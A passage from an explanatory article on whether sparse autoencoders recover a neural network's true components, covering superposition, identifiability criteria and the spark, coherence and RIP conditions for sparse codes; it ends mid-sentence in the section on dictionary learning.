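# Judging whether learned representations recover the true components of a neural network

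## What a learned dictionary is supposed to recover

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, and its individual units seldom correspond to anything a person would name. Researchers therefore train a second model on the internal states of the first, hoping that the second model's units will match the concepts or operations the first one uses. The most common model of this kind, the sparse autoencoder, yields thousands or millions of candidate parts, many of which look sensible to a human reader. It is harder to tell whether they are the network's own parts, because nobody has a list of a real network's true parts to compare them with.

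### Activations, directions and superposition

When a network processes an input, such as one word of a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A layer with 768 units produces 768 numbers per word, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions. The natural place to look for concepts is in single units, or neurons, and some neurons do represent one concept. For example, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that is the source of much of this field's vocabulary, describes neurons in an image model that detect curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

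The alternative is to treat a concept as a direction in the space of activations. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". When several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. The strengths can depend on the input in complicated ways, and only the step from strengths to activations has to be a weighted sum.

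Directions need not line up with neurons, and this alone can make neurons polysemantic. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that if two perpendicular directions aligned with two neurons are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts remain perfectly separable. Superposition is more troublesome because some component directions must overlap. A network in superposition uses more of these directions than it has dimensions, and a space with m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions.

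In a small example, a layer has two units and three components, whose directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). A simple way to read back the components' strengths is to project the activation onto each direction and replace negative results with zero (the ReLU function).

| True strengths | Activation | Projections | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
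| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 2, 2, 0 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one component is active, the readout is exact because the overlap produces negative numbers, which the ReLU sets to zero. When two are active, the readout identifies the right components but halves their strengths. This error comes from the readout, since 2, 2, 0 is the only set of non-negative strengths with at most two active components that gives this activation, and a slower search would find it. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

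Representing more components than there are dimensions works well only if the components are rarely active together. If each of three components is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000. Elhage and colleagues observed the effect of sparsity in small networks that had to represent five components in two dimensions. The networks represented only the two most important components when all five were active most of the time. When the components were rarely active, the networks represented more than two, with some interference.

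### The sparse linear model and the sparse autoencoder

All of this fits in one equation:

x = Dz + b

Here x is the activation, a list of m numbers. D is the dictionary, a matrix with one unit-length column, called an atom, for each of N components. The code z lists the strengths of the N components for this input, nearly all of them zero, and b is a constant offset. In the example above, m is 2, N is 3 and b is zero. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions that the usual version of the hypothesis adds to the equation: N is much larger than m, no two atoms overlap by more than a small amount, and at most k entries of z are nonzero, with k much smaller than N. Papers in the field usually call the components "features". Many use the same word for the units of a trained autoencoder, which blurs the distinction between the network's true components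 and what the autoencoder has learned.

Real activations may not fit the equation. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes up two dimensions rather than a single direction. Costa and colleagues argue that concepts in a hierarchy, such as an animal and its species, also fit the standard picture poorly. But the standard tools assume the equation holds, so it is fair to begin by judging them against it.

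Finding D and z from a large sample of activations is an old problem, sparse dictionary learning, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, stated the recovery of a network's features in those terms. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tackles it with two maps. With hats for learned quantities, they are:

encoder: ẑ = σ(E(x − b̂) + e)

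decoder: x̂ = D̂ẑ + b̂

The encoder multiplies the centred activation by a matrix E, adds a bias e and applies a function σ that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of ẑ belongs to one latent, a hidden unit of the autoencoder. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of D̂, the learned dictionary. Training adjusts all the parameters to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(ẑ)

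The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S penalises codes with many or large entries, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some versions add a small term to revive latents that have stopped firing. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input.

The main variants differ in how they make the code sparse:

- The L1 variant, the original one, uses a ReLU for σ and the sum of the code's entries for S.
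- TopK, the subject of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), keeps the k largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty at all.
- BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in a paper of that name, keeps the n × k largest entries across a batch of n inputs, so that one input can use more latents than another.
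- JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), gives each latent a learned threshold, passes larger values through unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) presented in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activation alone, so that the first latents have to cover general concepts.
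- Matching Pursuit SAEs, the proposal of Costa and colleagues, choose latents one at a time: take the atom with the largest projection on what remains of the activation, subtract its share, and repeat.

Much of this variety exists because the L1 penalty makes the codes too small, since it penalises the strength of the active atoms as well as their number. With a single atom, a true strength of 2 and λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest when the code is 1.8. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that training can also lower the penalty by shrinking the encoder and enlarging the decoder to match, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Fixing the atoms at length 1 prevents this.

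In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tested the L1 version on artificial data with known directions, and the decoder's columns came close to those directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) then applied the method to a small one-layer language model. According to Anthropic's summary of that work, 512 neurons gave more than 4,000 features. Dictionaries have since grown to tens of millions of latents. These numbers don't measure how many concepts a network has, because researchers choose the dictionary's width before training. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary with 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million ever fired.

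### Directions, codes and mechanism

The claim that an autoencoder recovered a network's components can mean that it found the right directions, that its latents fire on the right inputs, or that it exposed the computation in the network's weights. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

A learned dictionary D̂ recovers the directions if its columns match those of D, apart from harmless differences such as their order. This is a property of the whole dictionary and does not depend on any particular input.

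Recovering the codes means that each latent is active when its component is present, inactive when it is absent, and ideally of the right strength. The table above shows a case where the directions are exactly right but a simple encoder still gets the strengths wrong. In language models the errors can be systematic. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained a series of dictionaries on a small model of children's stories. In one with 300 latents, a single latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In one with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent for that name fired instead. A direction for "female" can be usable even when its latent misses cases like this. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAEs against exact ground truth, reports an extreme version in which an atom's latent never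 fires for a component, yet adding the atom to the activations can still steer that component with high specificity.

How well a component can be recovered also depends on the encoder, so a poor score for one kind of encoder does not show that the component is missing from the activations. Shi and colleagues analyze two components that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. The best linear readout explains half of the variation in each component, no matter how rarely they occur. A readout with a ReLU explains about 95% if each is active on one input in twenty.

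The mechanism is what the network does with its components, and it is encoded in the weights. Suppose a neuron in the next layer reads the two-unit layer above with weights (1, 0). Its connections to the three components then have strengths 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network may use all three components, or it may use only the first, with the other two connections being by-products of the overlap. Even a perfect dictionary with perfect codes can't show which is true, because it describes what the layer contains and not which parts of it the later computation depends on. Weight decomposition instead splits the network's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original, with only a few of them necessary on any one input. The largest example that Shi and colleagues discuss splits about 28 million parameters of a small language model into 38,912 pieces.

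### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong components

These distinctions matter because a sparse sum of learned atoms can reconstruct the activations with low error even when the atoms are not the true components. A two-dimensional example is enough to show this.

Let the true components be d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), with only one active at a time, and suppose a learned dictionary has the atoms a₁ = (2, −1) and a₂ = (−1, 2). When the first component is active with strength 3, the activation is (3, 0), which equals 2a₁ + a₂. When the second is active with strength 3, the activation is (0, 3), which equals a₁ + 2a₂. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, and at every other strength too. The coefficients are all positive, so a ReLU encoder can produce them. Yet neither atom is a true direction, and both latents fire on every input even though only one component is active.

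The same construction works for any dictionary. Take an invertible matrix M, one whose effect another matrix M⁻¹ can undo. Then

Dz = (DM⁻¹)(Mz)

and the new dictionary DM⁻¹ with the new codes Mz gives exactly the same activations as the old pair. There are infinitely many choices of M. Elhage and colleagues make a related point about the network itself: transform a word embedding by M, build M⁻¹ into the weights that follow, and the outputs are identical, so the original axes have no special standing.

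The sparsity penalty should make training favour the true dictionary. In the example, the true code has one active entry and the false code has two. With the atoms rescaled to length 1, the L1 penalty is 3λ for the true dictionary and about 6.7λ for the false one. With λ at zero, training would favour neither. When the researchers at Conjecture set the penalty too low, their autoencoders reconstructed the data well but recovered the true directions poorly. Sparsity can also favour the wrong dictionary. If d₁ and d₂ always occurred together, a single atom halfway between them would need one active latent, while the true dictionary would need two. Good reconstruction with poor recovery also occurs beyond two dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports autoencoders that explained 71% of the variance in artificial data while recovering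 under a tenth of its components.

### The order of an assessment

Assessors must first state what a dictionary is claimed to recover, because showing that its atoms are the network's directions takes different evidence from showing that its latents fire when a concept is present. They must also specify in advance which differences from the truth count as harmless.

The next question is whether recovery is possible at all. In the last row of the table, the activations no longer contain the necessary information. In the example with a₁ and a₂, the information is still there, but a training objective without a penalty cannot distinguish the right answer from wrong ones. A good result in either case would be luck, and working this out on paper takes less time than discovering it after a long training run.

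Scoring a method makes sense only after that, and the first scores should come from artificial data or purpose-built networks whose components are known by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe such tests as a lower bound, because a method that fails when the data obey x = Dz + b exactly is unlikely to work on a real language model. Passing is weaker evidence, because real activations may not satisfy the equation.

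The last step is to test dictionaries on real networks, where there is no answer key. A researcher can still check whether separate training runs produce similar dictionaries, whether trained dictionaries outperform random ones, and whether changing a component changes the network's behaviour as predicted. Each check can show that a dictionary is wrong, but how strongly passing them suggests that it is right depends on the earlier steps.

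## State what would count as recovery

Suppose two components have true strengths (2, 1) on some input, and an encoder returns (3, 1). This output alone doesn't show whether the encoder works. One encoder might always return three times the second strength and half the first. Each latent then tracks a single component, so the reordering and rescaling do no harm. Another encoder might return the sum and difference of the strengths, which also gives (3, 1) here, but neither latent tracks a single component. Before scoring, an assessor has to decide whether the second encoder would count as a success.

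### Recovery up to a class of changes

Identifiability theory, which studies when data determine a model's hidden quantities, offers a precise way to state that decision. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, set it out with two maps. The generator g turns the true strengths z into an observation x. In the sparse linear model, g(z) = Dz + b. The encoder f turns x into learned strengths ẑ. The encoder identifies the components up to a class G if there is one function h in G such that, for every z that can occur,

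f(g(z)) = h(z)

G is the equivalence class, the set of changes that the assessor has agreed to treat as harmless. Requiring ẑ = z would be pointless because the activations don't determine the order of the latents or the units of their strengths.

Three classes are standard:

| Class | Example of h(z₁, z₂) | Output for (2, 1) | Output for (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation with rescaling | (3z₂, 0.5z₁) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
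| Elementwise nonlinear | (z₁³, tanh z₂) | (8, 0.76) | (8, 0) |
| Affine | (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |

Permutation with rescaling reorders the strengths and multiplies each by a nonzero constant. The elementwise nonlinear class also allows reordering, but passes each strength through its own smooth invertible function. The affine class allows any invertible matrix plus a constant offset, so each latent may mix all the components. The last column shows that the affine encoder still has two active latents when the second component is absent.

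Even the strictest class leaves a choice about signs. Joshi and colleagues allow negative constants, but the latents of a ReLU autoencoder can't go below zero, so a component that takes both signs needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs. The assessor has to say whether a pair counts as one recovered component or two.

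The kind of recovery needed depends on how the representation will be used. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) calls recovery up to a linear map weak and recovery up to permutation and rescaling strong. Weak recovery may be enough for classification, since the boundaries between classes stay the same up to a global rotation. But it is useless for a causal discovery method that tests whether individual hidden variables are independent of the observations, because a rotation mixes the variables.

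Interpretability claims split in much the same way. The claim that gender can be read linearly from a layer requires only affine recovery, since a linear readout can undo the mixing. The claim that one particular latent represents gender, or that switching it off removes gender and nothing else, requires each latent to follow a single component. Elementwise nonlinear recovery can support claims about when a latent fires and on which inputs it fires more strongly, but the claim that a component is twice as strong on one input as on another requires recovery up to permutation and rescaling.

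The nonlinear class is mostly irrelevant for sparse autoencoders because their decoder is linear. If a latent took the values 1 and 8 for true strengths of 1 and 2, the decoder could not reconstruct both activations. The class matters more when the decoder is nonlinear.

### What a criterion must ignore

A criterion for recovery must give the same result for any two encoders that differ only by a change within the chosen class, and a worse result when the change falls outside it. A criterion can fail by being so strict that it rejects encoders for reordering their latents, or so lax that it accepts mixtures as components.

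*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) shows how much the choice of criterion can matter. In one experiment, networks were trained to classify artificial data with known hidden variables, and each network had as many outputs as there were variables. Every version scored almost perfectly when the criterion allowed an arbitrary linear map. When it allowed only permutation and rescaling, only the version with sparse, non-negative variables and a ReLU output converged to a good score. The others still mixed the variables.

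Joshi and colleagues add four requirements for any score of recovery:

- With the encoder held fixed, correlations among the true components should not change the score.
- The score should be perfect if the encoder keeps everything that varies independently, and lower if it loses any of it.
- Extra latents that add no information should make no difference.
- An encoder unrelated to the truth should score about zero, whatever its width and however small the sample.

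None of the common scores they tested meets all four.

Disputes about whether two models share a representation can arise because studies use different criteria. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four studies that reached conflicting conclusions about the same kinds of models. Some compared which inputs are nearest neighbours, and others compared the distances between inputs. Stretching all distances nonlinearly while keeping their order preserves every set of neighbours but can lower a score based on distances. Two models can therefore meet the neighbour criterion and fail the stronger distance criterion without contradiction.

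### Dictionaries wider or narrower than the truth

The definition so far assumes as many latents as components, which is rarely the case for a sparse autoencoder. Joshi and colleagues extend it by selection. Choose a set S of true components and an equally large set T of latents, and let π keep only the chosen entries of a list. The encoder identifies the components in S up to G if some h in G satisfies

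π_T(f(g(z))) = π_S(h(z))

With two true components, the main cases look like this:

| Case | Example of the latents | What the encoder identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Partial recovery | 2z₁ | The first component only |
| Duplication | 1.3z₁, −0.7z₂, 0.9z₁, −1.5z₂ | Both components, from the first two latents |
| Mixing | z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂, 2z₁ + z₂ | Both components, but only up to an affine map |
| Spreading | sin z₁, cos z₁, sin z₂, cos z₂ | Neither from a single latent, both from pairs |

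This definition is lenient because it places no condition on latents outside T. If 100 of a dictionary's 10,000 latents match true components, the dictionary identifies those 100 regardless of the other 9,900. A claim of recovery should therefore include both the share of true components found and the share of latents that match a true component.

A definition of recovery also has to cover duplicate latents. They don't undermine the claim that a dictionary contains a concept, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to remove the concept by switching off one latent, because the copy remains.

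A component spread over several latents doesn't fit the selection rule. If z₁ is an angle stored as its sine and cosine, for example, a sine of 0.5 could mean 30 or 150 degrees, and the cosine is needed to tell which. Joshi and colleagues deal with such cases by allowing a readout that combines several latents. But if the readout can be any function, it can undo any invertible scrambling, so every encoder that loses no information will pass. A reasonable limit, which their example satisfies, is that each component has its own group of latents and no latent belongs to two groups.

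### Redundant components and the level of description

Some components determine others, which makes it unclear how many there are to recover. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a resistor in a circuit. Four quantities affect the measurements: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Two laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀))

V = IR

R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α depends on the material. Suppose R₀ is 100 ohms at 20 °C and α is 0.004 per degree. At 45 °C the resistance is 110 ohms, so a current of 0.2 amperes requires 22 volts. Temperature and current together fix resistance and voltage. The effective dimensionality is the number of components minus the number of independent constraints, here 4 − 2 = 2.

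An encoder with one latent for temperature and one for current omits half the quantities but keeps all the information. An encoder with latents for temperature and resistance also has two perfect matches but loses the current, so counting matches cannot distinguish the two encoders. Ordinary correlation between quantities does not reduce the effective dimensionality. For example, if a thermostat makes current and temperature tend to move together, each can still vary when the other is fixed.

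Joshi and colleagues consider the list of four and the list of two equally valid. The lists describe the circuit at different levels, and choosing between them depends on the task, so the representation alone isn't enough to decide.

Choosing a sparse autoencoder's width is a similar choice of level. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find a unique, complete list of indivisible components. Some latents from a larger autoencoder improved a smaller one when inserted into it, so the smaller one's list was incomplete. But a second autoencoder trained on the larger one's decoder directions often split them into combinations of the smaller one's latents, so the larger one's list was not indivisible either. Leask advises choosing a width that suits the task, unless a different method can find better units. An assessor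 who takes this advice has to specify the level before calling a latent too broad or too narrow.

### Does a real network have one true set of components?

In an artificial test, whoever builds the data decides what the components are. For a trained language model, researchers disagree about what kind of thing a component is and whether there is a single correct list of components.

Components may be one-dimensional directions even when the activations form a circle, such as one on which the months appear in order. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that such circles can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs one-dimensional components. The circle would then be a by-product of how the network packs separate months together. The paper acknowledges a possible exception in directions that seem to hold a coordinate or a trigonometric value, which doesn't behave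 like the strength of a concept.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue for curved shapes, or manifolds, as components. They ran sentences that varied mainly in one respect, such as the day, the temperature or a colour, through the language model Llama 3.1 8B. In layer 19, the activations for days formed a cycle, and those for colours formed a bowl-like surface with hue running around it. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly. This shows that the geometry affects behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about what the components are, because fading out a "Wednesday" direction while fading in a "Thursday" direction would probably produce much the same result.

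Bhalla and colleagues propose a model in which an activation is a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the usual sum of directions. They don't claim that real networks obey the model, but it changes what recovery would mean. The ideal is what they call capture, in which a small, fixed group of atoms spans the space containing the manifold and reconstructs every point on it. An autoencoder can instead tile the manifold, using different latents for different stretches. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates tiling with autoencoders that cover a single circle with 4, 8 or 24 latents. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that the autoencoders they tested used many more latents per manifold than capture would require, and that the latents' roles overlapped.

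If manifolds are the right units, allowing only permutation and rescaling is too strict. Two perpendicular atoms can span the plane of a circle, and so can the same pair rotated by 30 degrees within that plane. A suitable equivalence class would allow any invertible change of axes within a manifold's subspace but no mixing between subspaces.

Even a sum of manifolds may be too simple. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to predict activations for combinations of two parameters, μ and σ, from one curve for each parameter. The predictions missed the true geometry, possibly because the parameters interact nonlinearly. The paper also mentions a proposal that concepts are convex regions whose points add up. If so, the same sum can be decomposed in more than one way. In one dimension, for example, if two concepts can each contribute anything from 0 to 1, a total of 1 could be 0.4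 + 0.6 or 0.7 + 0.3.

There can also be more than one valid explanation of what a network computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

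They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm's variables do. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but not to one, and preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

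The counts come from toy networks, and a Boolean circuit is a different kind of explanation from a dictionary, so they are weak evidence about how many dictionaries would fit a language model. Every weight in the networks was known, so the multiplicity comes from the criteria, and a stricter criterion might leave fewer candidates. But the experiment does show, contrary to a common inference, that passing a demanding causal test doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the right one. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

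An assessor can avoid settling the dispute by claiming only that if the activations are sparse sums of one-dimensional components, these latents match those components up to permutation and rescaling. Evidence against that assumption then counts against the claim of recovery.

### Finding the truth and finding the same thing every time

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that are both called identifiability. A method has statistical identifiability if any two encoders that minimise the training loss on unlimited data agree up to a transformation from the chosen class and a small error ε. It has structural identifiability if every such encoder agrees with the true components, up to a transformation from that class and a small error.

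Structural identifiability generally implies statistical identifiability, because two encoders that are both close to the truth are close to each other. The converse does not hold, because runs can agree on the wrong components. For example, when two components always occur together, every run may learn the same merged atom.

Agreement between runs, like agreement with the truth, depends on the class of transformations allowed. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average mismatch, relative to the overall spread of the representations, was 0.219 when they allowed only a permutation, 0.150 with a rotation and 0.131 with any linear map.

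For sparse autoencoders on real models, only the statistical property is testable, and Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello treat it as a prerequisite for the structural one. Under their definition, a single reordering, with sign changes allowed, must match both the dictionaries and the codes of two runs. Matching the dictionaries alone is not enough because, as they prove, for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on the same inputs.

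The prerequisite holds only for the class used in the comparison. Bhalla and colleagues argue that runs may disagree because a manifold has many equally good bases or tilings. Two runs whose atoms span the same plane at different angles would both have found the plane, but they would fail a test that allows only reordering and sign changes. Such disagreement rules out recovery of individual directions but not of the subspace.

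## Check whether sparse components can be recovered at all

Before training an autoencoder, an assessor can work out whether the activations contain enough information to identify their components. The easiest case to analyse is when the assessor knows the true dictionary D and lacks only the code z. If an activation fits two different sparse codes in this case, it will still fit both when D must also be learned.

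### When a known dictionary determines the code

If a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes produce the same activation, so we need sparsity to select one. Whether sparsity is enough depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. Atoms are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them is zero with weights that are not all zero. A dictionary with two identical atoms has a spark of 2. Any m + 1 atoms in m dimensions are dependent, so the spark of a dictionary with more than m atoms is at most m + 1.

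If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different k-sparse codes. Suppose z and z′ are both k-sparse and Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0. Each code has at most k nonzero entries, so z − z′ has at most 2k. If z − z′ had any nonzero entries, the corresponding atoms would form a linearly dependent set of at most 2k atoms, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k. So z = z′.

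Every activation's k-sparse code is unique only if every set of 2k or fewer atoms is linearly independent. If some such set is dependent, a weighted sum of its atoms equals zero, and moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation.

The condition concerns the code, not the activation itself. Giryes and Elad (2013) examine this distinction in *Can We Allow Linear Dependencies in the Dictionary*. They built a dictionary of 2,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, half of them mixtures of three random atoms from the other half. A mixture and its three ingredients are linearly dependent, so the spark was only 4. Given random measurements of signals made from these atoms, a standard search for sparse codes almost never found the true code but usually recovered the signal.

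### Three directions in a plane

For the three unit vectors at 120 degrees from the first section, whether sparse codes are unique depends on the signs of the strengths. Any two of the vectors are independent, but d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, so the spark is 3. One-sparse codes are unique because 3 is greater than 2. Two-sparse codes would need a spark of at least 5 to be unique, which is impossible in a plane.

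The failure is easy to exhibit. Because the three atoms sum to zero, subtracting the same number t from all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. Starting from strengths (2, 1, 0), this gives the codes (2 − t, 1 − t, −t), and three of them are two-sparse:

| t | Code | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0.87) |
| 1 | (1, 0, −1) | (1.5, 0.87) |
| 2 | (0, −1, −2) | (1.5, 0.87) |

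Only the first code is non-negative. A positive t makes the third strength negative, and a negative t makes all three positive, which exceeds the limit of two active entries. The same argument works for any non-negative code with at most two active entries, because its smallest entry is zero. So non-negativity restores uniqueness for two-sparse codes here.

It does so only together with the limit of two active components, because the code (3, 2, 1) is also non-negative and gives the same activation. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) gives a condition under which a k-sparse non-negative code is the only non-negative code for its activation, even among codes with more active components. Every nonzero list of weights that D maps to zero must have at least k + 1 positive entries and at least k + 1 negative ones. The example fails this condition because D maps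 (1, 1, 1) to zero, and that list has no negative entries.

Non-negativity doesn't always help. If we replace d₃ with its opposite, (0.5, 0.87), the spark is still 3, but now d₁ + d₂ = d₃, so the non-negative codes (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) give the same activation. A language model would have this problem if its direction for "queen" were exactly the sum of its directions for "royal" and "female". In general, if two different non-negative k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same activation, the entries of z − z′ are the weights of a linear dependence among the atoms. The positive weights come from z and the negative ones from z′, so there are at most k of each.

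### Checking a large dictionary

For a dictionary of realistic size, with N = 24,576 atoms in m = 768 dimensions and at most k = 32 active at once, checking the spark condition exhaustively means testing about 10¹⁹² sets of 64 atoms. A method that is efficient for every dictionary is unlikely to exist. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) proved in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* that computing the spark is NP-hard, so such a method would imply P = NP. Showing that the condition fails can be easy, however, because one linearly dependent set of 64 or fewer atoms is enough.

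The mutual coherence μ is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, which in this case takes about 300 million comparisons. Codes are unique if

(2k − 1)μ < 1

This bound works because the inner products of 2k unit-length atoms form a square matrix with ones on the diagonal and entries of size at most μ elsewhere. If the sizes of the off-diagonal entries in every row add up to less than 1, the matrix is invertible and the atoms are independent. Each row has 2k − 1 such entries, so their sizes add up to at most (2k − 1)μ. For the vectors at 120 degrees, μ is 1/2. The sum is then at most 1/2 for k = 1, which guarantees that one-sparse codes are unique. For k = 2 the limit is 3/2, so the bound does not settle whether two-sparse codes are unique.

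This test is crude. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive the smallest coherence that N unit vectors in m dimensions can have, known as the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((N − m) / (m(N − 1)))

For the dictionary above this is 0.036, so even atoms spread as evenly as possible would pass the test only up to k = 14. Random atoms would have a coherence of about 0.21 and pass only up to k = 2. A single pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.5 lowers the limit to k = 1, however well separated the other 24,574 are. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that recovery is impossible.

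A third condition, the restricted isometry property (RIP), measures how close the atoms come to being dependent. A dictionary has the property at sparsity s with constant δ if, for every s-sparse code z,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

If this holds for s = 2k with δ below 1, no nonzero 2k-sparse code maps to zero, so the spark is greater than 2k. The RIP also bounds the error caused by noise. If noise of length at most ε has been added to the activation, the sparsest code that fits within the noise is at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) away from the true one, according to Giryes and Elad. With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.22 when δ is 0.2, but 2 when δ is 0.99. In the second case the spark condition still holds, but the bound is too loose to be useful for a component with a strength of 1.

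Coherence gives an upper limit on the RIP constant, δ ≤ (s − 1)μ, but Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing the exact value is NP-hard, as it is for the spark. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) shows that an efficient test for the RIP could also be used to answer questions about the spark. Random dictionaries satisfy the RIP with high probability if they have enough dimensions, so the designer of an artificial test can rely on it without checking. This guarantee doesn't cover a trained network's directions, which aren't drawn at random, but researchers can check an approximate version of the RIP on the codes a trained autoencoder produces.

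### How many dimensions recovery takes

A unique sparsest code can still be impractical to find, because finding the sparsest code is NP-hard. Researchers usually look instead for the code with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), which a computer can find efficiently. Bandeira and colleagues prove that this search finds every k-sparse code exactly if the RIP holds at sparsity 2k with δ below 1/3.

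A rule of thumb for when the L1 search works is that the number of dimensions should be at least

m ≈ 2k ln(N/k)

The short formula, 2k ln(N/k), comes from *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010), which proves that 2k ln(N/k) + 1.25k + 1 dimensions are enough to recover k active atoms out of N. With 24,576 atoms and 32 active, the short formula gives 425 dimensions and the full one 466, so 768 dimensions are plenty. With 64 active, the short formula gives 762 and the full one 843, so 768 is borderline.

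For 768 dimensions and 24,576 atoms, the different conditions set very different limits:

| Condition | Largest k it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Spark, random atoms | 384 |
| L1 search, random atoms | 57 |
| Coherence, most evenly spread atoms | 14 |
| Coherence, random atoms | 2 |

The gap between 384 and 57 is roughly how much we lose by using a search that finishes in reasonable time. The coherence limits are even lower because they must hold for the worst possible code and depend only on the most strongly correlated pair of atoms.

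The rule assumes that the dictionary is known, its entries are independent Gaussian random numbers, the code is exactly k-sparse, and there is no noise. It guarantees only that the search will very probably recover a given code, not that it will recover all k-sparse codes with the same dictionary. Noise is the least serious of these problems, since *Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements* (2014) gives about the same number of dimensions for approximate recovery from noisy data.

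The formula gives a number of dimensions that is sufficient but may not be necessary. But in experiments by Bandeira and colleagues with codes of length 100, the L1 search goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding within a narrow range of dimensions, so the formula is a reasonable guide to both when recovery will succeed and when it will fail. It is only a rough guide for a language model. Training may have made recovery easier by placing components that often occur together at right angles to each other, or harder by giving related concepts similar directions. An autoencoder's simple encoder can also fail where a full search succeeds, as in the first section's example.

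### When the dictionary has to be learned

Learning D and z together looks much harder, since each activation now has to help determine both. The surprising answer, from *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* by Hillar and Sommer (2011), is that the same spark condition is enough if the data are varied enough. Suppose the true dictionary has N atoms and a spark greater than 2k. Then there is a set of

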